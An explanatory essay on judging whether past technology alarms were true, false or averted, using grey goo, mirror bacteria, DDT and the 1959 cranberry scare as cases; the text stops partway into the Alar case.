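# Past technology alarms: how to judge which were true, false or averted, and what they say about AI risk

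## What makes an alarm true, false or averted

A technology alarm is a public warning that a technology or hazard will cause serious harm. Since the middle of the twentieth century, people have raised alarms over pesticides, nuclear reactors, power lines, genetically modified crops, infected beef and new strains of flu. Alarms over machines that replace workers are much older. Some of these warnings were right, some were wrong, and a few remain in dispute decades later. Whenever a new warning appears, as with artificial intelligence now, people who take it seriously cite asbestos and people who doubt it cite some panic that came to nothing.

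Past alarms are hard to sort because people respond to warnings, and a response that works leaves little damage to see. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok observes that the captain of the Titanic gets the blame for hitting the iceberg but would have got little credit for missing it. Tabarrok also describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never arrived. The critic had overlooked the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. The evidence for this hazard is clearer than in many other cases. It does not depend on the absence of those cancers, because scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, two years before governments agreed the treaty.

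If no disaster follows an alarm, that is some evidence that the alarm was false, but the evidence is weaker the more likely the response was to work. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a hazard is as likely to be real as not, and that the planned response has a 60% chance of stopping it if it is real. That makes a 30% chance of an averted disaster, a 20% chance of a disaster that happens despite the response, and a 50% chance of a false alarm. If nothing happens, the observer can rule out the second possibility. The odds of an averted disaster against a false alarm are still 30 to 50, but the chance that the hazard was real drops from 50% to 37.5%. It would have stayed at 50% if the response had been certain to work, and dropped to zero if the response had been useless.

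Whether the hazard was real and whether anyone did something effective about it are therefore separate matters, and a judge has to settle both.

| Was the hazard real as described? | Effective action taken | No effective action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Averted disaster: little harm follows | Vindicated warning: the harm occurs. It is also a missed warning if those responsible had denied, ignored or played down the hazard |
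| No | False alarm with a precaution: no harm, but someone pays for a response that nobody needed | False alarm without a precaution: no harm, and little cost beyond the worry |

Three of the four outcomes involve no visible harm. A warning about a disaster that was averted also counts as correct if good evidence, other than the harm itself, shows that the hazard was real.

Many alarms don't fit a single category. Campaigners may claim that a chemical kills wildlife and also that it is causing an epidemic of cancer. If the wildlife claim holds and the cancer claim fails, the verdict is mixed, and averaging the two would misdescribe both. Other cases are undecided, and Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, use the label "the jury is still out" for hazards on which the data are uncertain or disputed. They found that people who list such cases as false alarms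 have mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. Sometimes the evidence was lacking because nobody had studied the hazard for long enough, or in enough people, to find out.

### Rose's paradox, the preparedness paradox and the self-defeating prophecy

People often run together three ideas about prevention, partly because two of them now share a name.

The prevention paradox, as the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose originally described it in 1981, is about where cases of a disease come from. If 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 have a 10% risk of a disease and the other 99,000 have a 1% risk, the high-risk group produces 100 cases and the low-risk group 990. The low-risk group accounts for about nine-tenths of the total because it is so large. A programme that fully protected every high-risk person would prevent 100 cases, while a measure that cut everyone else's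 risk from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 99. Yet the risk to each of those 99,000 people would fall by only one in a thousand. Rose's own illustration was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for about half the cases, against 13% for mothers aged 40 and over.

Researchers still use the term this way. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* applies it to alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for more of the total burden of disease than heavy drinkers because there are more of them. People resist this reasoning even though the arithmetic is simple. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John describes an epidemiologist who lectured on Rose's reasoning and afterwards complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway, asking why anyone would bother with people like that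 when there were boy-racers about. John doubts that this is mere irrationality. People have a moral reason to help those in most danger and another to reduce total harm, and Rose's figures show that the two can conflict.

This affects whether a precaution is worth its harms, but not whether the hazard was real. A measure that gives each person a one in 1,000 chance of benefit is worthless if it also carries a one in 1,000 chance of equal harm. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though fatal complications occurred at a rate of only about one in 1,000 a year.

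The preparedness paradox occurs when good preparation limits the damage from a danger, and people take the limited damage as proof that the danger was never serious. For example, after a levee keeps a river out for decades, people may come to believe that the land behind it does not flood and build houses there.

Since COVID-19, many writers have called this, too, the "prevention paradox". *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges et al., 2026) does so and explains well how the mistake arises. When a disease puts a large share of the infected in hospital, even a small number of infections at one time will fill the beds. Controls must therefore keep infections rare, so most people know nobody who is ill. Almost everyone knows someone who recently had a common cold, because nobody tries to control it. Personal experience can thus make the dangerous disease seem more remote than the mild one.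 The paper also calls not knowing anyone ill during a pandemic a strong indicator of successful control. That goes too far on its own, since people would also know nobody ill if the disease had never spread easily. The paper's comparison with regions that acted late or too little, where many people did know someone infected or even severely ill, is better support.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that prompts the actions that stop it coming true. Unlike the preparedness paradox, which concerns people's beliefs, it concerns the causes of what happens. The American sociologist Robert Merton set out the idea in 1936, arguing that a public prediction about society becomes a new element in the situation it describes. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate while workers grew poorer. Socialist preaching helped workers to organise and bargain collectively, which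 slowed the process Marx had predicted. In the biblical story of Jonah, Nineveh is similarly spared because its people hear that the city will fall and mend their ways.

A self-defeating prophecy need not lead to the preparedness paradox, because everyone may understand that the warning saved them. The paradox can also occur without a prophecy, as when engineers strengthen a levee with no public warning. Keeping the two apart also helps when someone whose prediction has failed claims that the warning prevented the disaster. That claim is true only if the warning made people act, or act more than they would have otherwise, and the action could have stopped the harm. Both conditions need evidence beyond the failed prediction itself.

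### False positives and false negatives

The other common terms come from medical testing and statistics. A false positive is a test result that shows a disease the patient does not have, which corresponds to a false alarm. A false negative is a result that misses a disease the patient has, which corresponds to a missed warning.

Hansen and Tickner use a narrower term, "regulatory false positive". Regulators must have suspected a risk and acted against it, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence begins at 67% on the scale they borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer is a false alarm in ordinary speech, but it does not qualify because no regulator acted on it. A hazard that is probably absent, at 60% confidence, does not qualify either and counts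 as undecided. This standard is reasonable for a study of over-regulation, but its strictness keeps the number of false positives low. Anyone who compares that number with the number of missed warnings should check whether the missed warnings had to pass an equally strict test.

A lower threshold for action means fewer missed warnings but more false alarms, and the best mix depends on the stakes. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would fully prevent a harm of £50 million. It pays for itself, on average, if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 2%. A government that acted on fifty such alarms, each with a 4% chance of being real, should expect forty-eight false alarms and two real hazards. It would spend £50 million and prevent £100 million of damage, so the policy would be right even though so many false alarms would make the experts look foolish. This holds only if someone can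 estimate the probabilities and the £1 million covers every cost of acting, including the harm done if people ignore later warnings because these proved false.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is meant for the common situation where nobody can estimate the probabilities with confidence. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that version, when there is a threat of serious damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. There are many other versions, which Garnett and Parsons (2017) arrange from weak to strong in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, though they warn that a single scale oversimplifies.

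In the weak form, of which Rio is their example, uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments may regulate if they have plausible grounds for expecting serious harm, and they will usually try to manage a risk before they consider banning its source. In the moderate form, which they illustrate with the European Commission's guidance, uncertainty can itself justify action once a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern. The measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as evidence comes in. The strong form shifts the burden of proof to the promoter of an activity, who must show that it is safe, and a ban is likely until then. The Wingspread Statement, written by a conference of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists, takes this form and applies to threats of harm to health or the environment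 even if the harm is not serious.

Critics of the principle complain that it focuses on worst cases, ignores what people lose when they don't get a useful technology, and stifles innovation. Its defenders reply that those losses are hypothetical, that a lack of precaution can also be very expensive, and that regulation sometimes stimulates innovation. Much of this dispute is about the strong form. The weak form rejects only the argument that governments should wait until they are certain. It leaves open how much evidence is enough and what governments should do once they have it. The strong form gives a definite answer, but it works badly when the precaution is itself dangerous. Banning a medicine may cause deaths, and those who propose a ban would often fail if they had to prove it safe by the same standard.

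In practice, the threshold of evidence for precaution varies. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 European Union laws and judicial decisions and found that legislators did not follow the Commission's guidance consistently. Judges did better because they tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard before accepting precaution. Knowing that officials acted "on the precautionary principle" therefore tells us very little about the evidence they had. The timing of their action also matters. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reserves "precaution" for action on a likely hazard and "prevention" for action on a known one. Governments could have taken precautions against smoking in the 1950s and 1960s but did not, and by the 1990s only prevention was possible.

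### The questions, in order

Someone judging an alarm can take the difficulties one at a time, but the order matters because each answer limits the possible answers to the next.

1. What exactly did the warning claim, and by what mechanism would the harm come about? A warning with no stated harm, scale or date can never turn out false, and so cannot turn out true either.
2. Which of its claims held? Each needs its own verdict.
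3. Does the absence of observed harm mean anything? It does only if someone looked in a way that would have found the harm.
4. What would have happened without the response? This is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it directly. Sometimes there is a comparator, a place or firm that took no precaution, such as an organisation that left the two-digit date bug in its computers as the year 2000 approached.
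5. Was the decision sound on what people knew at the time? A sensible precaution can meet a hazard that proves unreal, and a reckless gamble can pay off.
6. What did the precaution cost, including any harm done by whatever people used or did instead?
7. How did the episode change people's response to later warnings? The fear is of a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard false warnings stop listening to true ones.
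8. What does the whole record imply for a new alarm? An answer needs a base rate, the share of past alarms that proved right, and the base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past alarms that someone has chosen as comparable with the new one.

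## Checking the claim and its mechanism: grey goo

The first step in judging an alarm is to identify what it claimed and how the harm was supposed to happen. Grey goo is a good example because the original warning was much more specific than the version most people remember.

In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular-scale machines that would build things by putting atoms in chosen places. An assembler could build another assembler. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous assemblers might outcompete real bacteria, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". "Grey goo" is the mass of copies that would be left.

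The warning depends on several conditions that a reader could check. Someone must build a machine that copies itself. The machine must work outdoors without laboratory supplies, getting its energy and raw materials from whatever it finds there, including living things. It must also multiply and spread faster than anyone can destroy it. Drexler added that the danger was greatest if people made no preparation, and that a simple laboratory accident could set it off. The passage doesn't say when this might happen.

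### The doubling sum and what limits it

Drexler estimated that a replicator of about a billion atoms, placing a million of them every second, would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time a bacterium needs in good conditions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the calculation. In ten hours, one machine working alone would make 36 copies. If the copies also replicate, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in the same ten hours.

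At a billion carbon atoms each, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, all 69 billion machines together would weigh less than one and a half milligrams. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, puts the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, with enough carbon in them for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. Drexler's replicators would reach that mass after about 106 doublings, which takes a little over 29 hours. However, Drexler's calculation was about a replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and he pointed out that the bottle would soon run dry, which would end the steady doubling.

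Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out what limits would apply outdoors. He called the eating of the environment "ecophagy". The machine he assumed was smaller and faster than Drexler's. It would copy itself in 100 seconds and could in theory consume the biosphere in a little over two hours.

Distance would protect much better against an accidental release than against an attack. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the globe from a single starting point, but only six hours if someone released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. A shortage of sulphur could also slow them. The designs Freitas examined contained roughly 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body contains about 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur might make copying take up to 41 times as long, though a better design might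 need less of it. Energy could be another limit, because diamond-like material stores more chemical energy than the same volume of wood or flesh. The machines might be unable to convert everything they consumed using only the energy it contained.

Waste heat is the most restrictive limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. The final doubling would then release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, a surface 4°C warmer than normal radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of that, leaving about 10¹⁶ watts for the machines. At that rate, the heat would take about 20 months (5 × 10⁷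 seconds) to escape. The machines could finish sooner only by making the Earth hotter or wasting much less energy.

| Average surface temperature | Final doubling, if building 1 kg releases 100 MJ | Final doubling, if building 1 kg releases 0.1 MJ |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C above normal in the model) | About 20 months | About 14 hours |
| 27°C | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| 100°C | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |

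The last column shows that the result depends heavily on the assumed inefficiency. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be achievable in theory. Freitas knew of no design that came near it, and noted that living things, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. The heat limit therefore applies to foreseeable engineering, but physics does not guarantee it.

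Freitas did not rule out grey goo, but he argued that it would be either slow or hot, and that people watching for it would have time to respond. This is reassuring only if someone is watching and has a weapon that works. They would have very little time in one of his own scenarios, in which airborne machines that fed on atmospheric gases could go from dimming sunlight by 1%, enough for existing instruments to notice, to blocking it out in about three and a half hours. In Finney (2000), *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the computer scientist Hal Finney welcomed the hard numbers but doubted whether anyone could build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, as this scenario requires.

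Contradicting Drexler, Freitas thought that a machine able to eat every kind of living thing would take long, deliberate effort to design and was very unlikely to appear by accident. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with self-copying, foraging machines.

### How the fear rose and faded

Grey goo reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. The essay, which people now cite in arguments about AI, proposed giving up research into the most dangerous self-copying technologies. Freitas wrote partly in response, and Joy replied that Freitas's defensive machines looked too dangerous to use. Freitas and Merkle later argued that a ban would fail and would mostly hold back responsible groups that might develop defences.

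Novelists also took up the idea. University of Toronto Magazine cites Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny evolving robots infect people. Around the same time, the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. In its reports, it discussed both runaway replicators and the possible toxicity of very small particles, although the products it wanted to stop could not copy themselves. In April 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo and had raised the risks of nanotechnology with the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science. Charles wrote the following year that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and regarded planet-eating robots as science fiction.

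Part of the confusion came from the word "nanotechnology". Drexler had used it for molecular machines that build things. By 2003, most people who said they worked in nanotechnology were making fine powders, coatings and small electronic parts. Drexler told the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015) that the term now often referred to "substantially unrelated areas of materials science". Because both fields used the same name, people who had heard that nanotechnology might destroy the world had some reason to be alarmed when they saw it advertised in a sun cream.

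Meanwhile Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was arguing that Drexler's machines could not work at all. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that there would be no room for them because they would be made of atoms too. He also said the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers. He said that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already assemble complicated molecules without them, and that an artificial device could bring reactive molecules together in a similar way. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that a machine relying on chemistry in water could make only the sorts of things that living cells make. Drexler insisted that the reactions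 could take place in a dry, mechanical system.

Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment to settle their dispute. Smalley's best point was that Drexler had not shown in chemical detail how an assembler would carry out its reactions. This cast doubt on the tough, dry, omnivorous replicators that the grey goo story depended on, but it didn't show that small self-copying things were impossible, since bacteria copy themselves.

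The fear faded quickly in 2004. In a report on nanotechnology commissioned by the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-replicating machines were close enough to concern regulators. That summer Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could hold its machinery in fixed positions and feed it purified chemicals. Its parts could make more parts, so production could still grow exponentially, but nothing inside could move about or live off natural materials. They accepted that someone might build a dangerous replicator on purpose, with great difficulty, and thought governments should prohibit it, but they considered new weapons a more pressing problem.

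### What verdict this allows

Drexler's conditional warning, that an omnivorous replicator let loose outdoors could do immense damage, remains untested. Nobody has built one, so forty years without grey goo are not evidence about how dangerous it would be. The separate claim that a simple accident could produce one looks much weaker, both because of Freitas's analysis and because Drexler later described a way of manufacturing without any such machine that could escape. Many newspaper readers in 2003 understood the warning to mean that the nanotechnology of the day might consume the planet. That was a false alarm, because no product or laboratory device at the time contained such a replicator.

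Regulation did not avert a disaster either. Governments did not adopt the moratorium, and the safety guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, completed in 1999–2000 dealt with machines that nobody knew how to make. The case for an indirect effect is stronger, because Drexler has complained that American officials kept public money away from molecular manufacturing to dissociate their programme from grey goo. The fear may have delayed the technology, but it averted a disaster only if it stopped a project that would otherwise have produced a free-living replicator, and there is no sign of one.

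The concern that nanoparticles are toxic has a different mechanism and much better evidence. Grains of a material that are a tenth as wide have ten times as much surface per gram on which to react with living tissue. Very small particles can also travel deep into the lungs. Scientists could test this because the particles already existed. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused inflammation and scarring much like that from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

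These findings, mainly from animals, show a hazard from particular particles, not from nanotechnology in general. They support the caution of the 2004 report, which recommended that factories treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous and that regulators assess them as new substances. Anyone who dismissed the whole nanotechnology alarm because grey goo was far-fetched would have dismissed this warning too.

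### Mirror bacteria, a warning with a firmer mechanism

A more recent alarm, about mirror bacteria, also concerns something small that would copy itself but does not yet exist. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create one.

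Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria might get into the body through ordinary small breaks in the skin or gut and then multiply unchecked, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. They also argue that, in the environment, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria and many predators might be unable to digest them, so the bacteria could persist in soil and water and repeatedly infect people, animals and plants. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

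Mirror bacteria would require far less invention than grey goo. Bacteria already copy themselves, find food and survive outdoors, and a mirror version would do the same wherever its food had no handedness or the matching one. Ordinary *E. coli* can already grow on nutrients with no handedness. Experiments show that the immune system has trouble cutting up mirror proteins for inspection and does not reliably make antibodies against them. It is less certain that mirror bacteria would cause a global disaster, because they could not use many common nutrients and no one knows whether freedom from predators would make up for that. Nobody can test the complete claim without making the organism, but researchers can safely study parts of the claim with mirror molecules.

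Both the grey goo and mirror-life warnings went against the interests of the people who gave them. Drexler advocated nanotechnology, and some of the 38 people who wrote the mirror-life warning had hoped to create mirror bacteria. But Drexler was describing a field that barely existed, whereas the mirror-life group includes specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, the subjects on which its argument depends. Most of its members say they began as sceptics. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, but it makes an elementary mistake less likely, and critics can look for one in the group's published technical report of about 300 pages.

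This warning has also changed what scientists do. Two of the people who issued it wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. If no mirror bacterium ever appears, there will be better evidence that people responded to the warning than there is for grey goo, but still no direct evidence of the hazard.

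The organism remains hypothetical. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), by Glickstein and four colleagues for the research organisation RAND, suggests that scientists might be able to develop it in the next ten to 30 years. The original group gave the same range, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Matthew Nicotra belonged to that group and co-wrote the guide. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on dangerous biological research that, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), bars federal funding for mirror life. Congress would need to pass new legislation to control privately funded work. No government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether one should.

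## Separating the hazard from the fear: pesticides and other chemicals

Unlike grey goo and mirror bacteria, pesticides have been in people's food for decades, and scientists have tested many of campaigners' claims about them. Some were right and others wrong, and the amount of public fear was a poor guide to which were right.

### Why fear and hazard come apart

When the sociologist Allan Mazur was growing up in the United States in the 1940s, shoe shops used X-ray machines to check whether shoes fitted. Doctors also X-rayed thousands of children, including Mazur, to shrink infected tonsils, and decades later researchers found that this treatment caused thyroid cancer. Few parents worried about these X-rays at the time. But by the 1980s, according to Mazur's *Why Do We Worry About Trace Poisons?* (1996), many Americans had become so afraid of chemicals and radiation that cynics spoke of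 "chemophobia".

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework to explain why some small hazards cause great alarm. An event, such as an accident or a report of pollution, produces signals, or pieces of information about the danger. These pass through "stations", including scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaign groups and friends. Each station passes on only some of what it receives and changes the emphasis. For example, a scientist may publish a range of estimates and a newspaper may print only the highest. People then interpret what reaches them according to their values and their friends' opinions, and decide whether to act.

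People's reactions to a hazard have further effects, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, French cheesemakers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%. Reactions can also increase the physical danger. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

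Kasperson and colleagues suggest that a signal grows stronger when information is plentiful, when experts dispute it, when it is dramatic and when it calls up powerful images. Plentiful information can have this effect even if it is inaccurate.

Signals can also fade (attenuation, in the framework's terms), as they did with leaded petrol. American companies began selling it in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. The following year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and newspapers covered the deaths heavily. But a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Public concern faded while motorists burned more and more lead. The exhaust harmed children's brains gradually, at doses that caused no obvious illness, so there was no single event to report. Between 1976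 and 1980, as refiners reduced the lead in American petrol, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

Attenuation can begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain also present in leaded petrol. Kasperson and colleagues report that the agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was so worried about them, although it knew people were also getting a significant dose from petrol. The public therefore heard about the risk of cancer from food and water but not from the air.

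Some hazards are easier to amplify than others. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who helped write the 1988 article, had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Two factors explained most of the differences. One was dread, which was high for hazards that people thought uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfair in whom they harmed. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible, slow to cause harm or poorly understood by science. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Pesticide residues frighten people on both counts, as mobile phone radiation later frightened some people.

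In one of these studies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, and X-rays 22nd. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. The League's members were not necessarily foolish, because it is reasonable to object more to a danger that someone else imposes. But that objection is about which risks are acceptable, not how many people a hazard will kill.

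### Availability cascades

Fear also spreads because people watch each other. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from people's common tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Every expression of alarm provides another example. People who know little about a chemical may reasonably assume that their worried neighbours know more, and their own worry then persuades others. People who doubt the danger may keep quiet, since no politician, for example, wants to seem careless about children's health. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and those who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

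An alarm that spreads through a cascade can still be true. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples. But the number of worried people may overstate how much independent evidence there is. If most of them are relying on the same report, anyone assessing the alarm should check that report.

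Experiments support part of this account. In a 2015 experiment described by Jagiello and Hills (2018), people passed information about the controversial antibacterial chemical triclosan along a chain and amplified the risk as they did so. In Jagiello and Hills's own experiment, messages about nuclear power, a dreaded subject, became more negative from person to person, and showing people the original balanced information again did not correct this. But a laboratory chain is much simpler than a country with newspapers, regulators and rival campaigns, and these results don't show how often real scares grow this way.

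Critics of the amplification framework complain that it can explain any outcome afterwards, because a strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. Nobody can tell whether a reaction is too strong without measuring the hazard separately. Yet Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, and they left open whether their ideas could ever predict a public reaction. The framework is therefore more useful for explaining a scare than for deciding whether it was justified.

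Fear would be good evidence that a hazard is real if people feared real hazards much more often than imaginary ones. If, for example, 60% of real hazards and 50% of imaginary ones caused a public outcry, an outcry should raise someone's estimate of the chance that a hazard is real from 50% to only about 55%.

### *Silent Spring*, claim by claim

In 1962 the American biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a bestselling attack on the careless use of pesticides, especially the insecticide DDT. Aircraft and lorries were spraying DDT over fields and suburbs, often in far larger amounts than the makers recommended. Mazur argues that two earlier protests had prepared Carson's readers. One, mostly on the political left, opposed radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and the other, mostly on the right, opposed adding fluoride to drinking water. Both movements said that tiny, invisible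 doses of a poison were building up in people who had not agreed to take it, but only the fallout protest had prestigious supporters. Carson repeatedly compared pesticides with fallout. This background helps to explain why the book drew such a strong reaction, but its claims about birds, insects and cancer each need to be judged separately.

Carson was right that DDT was harming birds' ability to breed. Her book described bald eagles raising fewer young and an experiment in which quail fed DDT laid a normal number of fertile eggs but few hatched. She did not identify the main mechanism in birds of prey, which was eggshell thinning. The British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe reported it in 1967, after comparing eggs in old collections with newer ones and finding that the shells of peregrine falcons and sparrowhawks had become much thinner soon after DDT came into use. In 1969 American researchers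 fed captive mallards DDE, which the body makes from DDT, and the ducks laid eggs with thinner shells that cracked more often. DDE interferes with the supply of calcium to the shell. It also builds up along the food chain, so birds that eat fish or other birds get the largest doses.

Species differ greatly in sensitivity, and chickens' eggs are hardly affected. But field records, experiments and a known mechanism together vindicate the warning for birds of prey and some fish-eating birds. Known nesting pairs of bald eagles in the United States outside Alaska rose from 417 in 1963 to nearly 10,000 by 2007. The ban on most uses of DDT was an important reason, though protecting the eagles from shooting and preserving their habitat also helped. Carson's opening chapter was a fable about a town that falls silent because its birds have died. The evidence on eagles and falcons does not show that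 songbirds in general were about to disappear.

The warning about insect resistance has held up. The few insects that survive spraying produce the next generation, so repeated spraying makes resistant insects more common. Carson reported that the number of species known to resist insecticides had risen from about a dozen before 1945 to 137 by 1960. The number is now above 500.

Human cancer is the hardest of the three. Carson suggested that pesticides were helping to cause a rise in cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans", based on sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people for liver cancer, testicular cancer and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Most studies that measured DDE in the blood of adult women found no link with breast cancer. However, a 2007 study used blood that Californian women had given between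 1959 and 1967, when DDT was still in heavy use. Among those who were under 14 when DDT came into wide use in 1945, the women with the most DDT in their blood had about five times the risk of breast cancer before the age of 50. The study had only 129 cases, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result suggests that many other studies measured exposure too late in life.

DDT may well have caused some cancers, but there is no good evidence that it caused an epidemic of them. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancers other than lung cancer fell slowly in the decades after 1950, and smoking caused most of the rise in lung cancer.

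### Did restricting DDT cost lives to malaria?

DDT also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and Mazur credits it with saving millions of lives in poor countries. Some of Carson's critics say that *Silent Spring* caused millions of deaths by turning governments against DDT. This is true only if people lost access to DDT, environmental pressure was the reason, and DDT would still have worked.

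The formal restrictions on DDT do not support the strongest version of the claim. In 1972 the EPA banned nearly all uses of DDT on American crops, but its order allowed use against disease and did not stop exports. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, also lets countries use DDT against insects that carry disease. The World Health Organization had given up its global campaign to eradicate malaria in 1969, before the American ban, partly because of cost and resistant mosquitoes. Sri Lanka cut its malaria cases from nearly three million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, and its government then made the mistake of the preparedness paradox by stopping spraying because the disease seemed to be beaten. By 1969 the country had more than half a million cases, and environmental campaigners were not to blame for them.

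Critics have a better case about the 1990s. A legal exemption is of little use to a poor country if donors will not pay for the spraying, and some donors were reluctant to fund DDT. Some environmental groups also wanted the new treaty to set a date for ending all use of DDT, and malaria specialists objected. In 1996 South Africa replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides, partly for environmental reasons. A species of mosquito that resisted pyrethroids returned, and annual malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. Cases fell sharply after South Africa brought back DDT, but the country also introduced a better drug in 2001, so the spraying does not explain the whole decline.

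Restricting DDT in agriculture may also have saved some lives. Spraying crops exposes far more mosquitoes to DDT than spraying the inside walls of houses does, so it encourages resistance. Carson had warned about resistant malaria mosquitoes and did not propose banning all insecticides. Hostility to DDT plausibly led to deaths in particular places, but nobody has a reliable total, and estimates in the tens of millions depend on the assumption that DDT would have kept working everywhere.

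### Cranberries in 1959 and apples in 1989

The US government's 1959 warning that some cranberries were dangerous to eat was a false alarm. On 9 November, just over two weeks before Thanksgiving, the health secretary Arthur Flemming announced that some cranberries from Washington and Oregon contained aminotriazole, a weedkiller that caused thyroid tumours in rats. He advised people not to buy cranberries unless they knew where the fruit came from. Shops removed them and sales collapsed. Inspectors later cleared nearly all of the crop, and the government compensated growers. Aminotriazole causes tumours in rats by disturbing thyroid hormones at high doses, and in 2001 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that it was unlikely to cause thyroid cancer in people that way.

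Reason's *Sources* (1998) recommended a booklet that listed the cranberry scare and the 1989 Alar scare among "unfounded" health panics, but the Alar case is more complicated.

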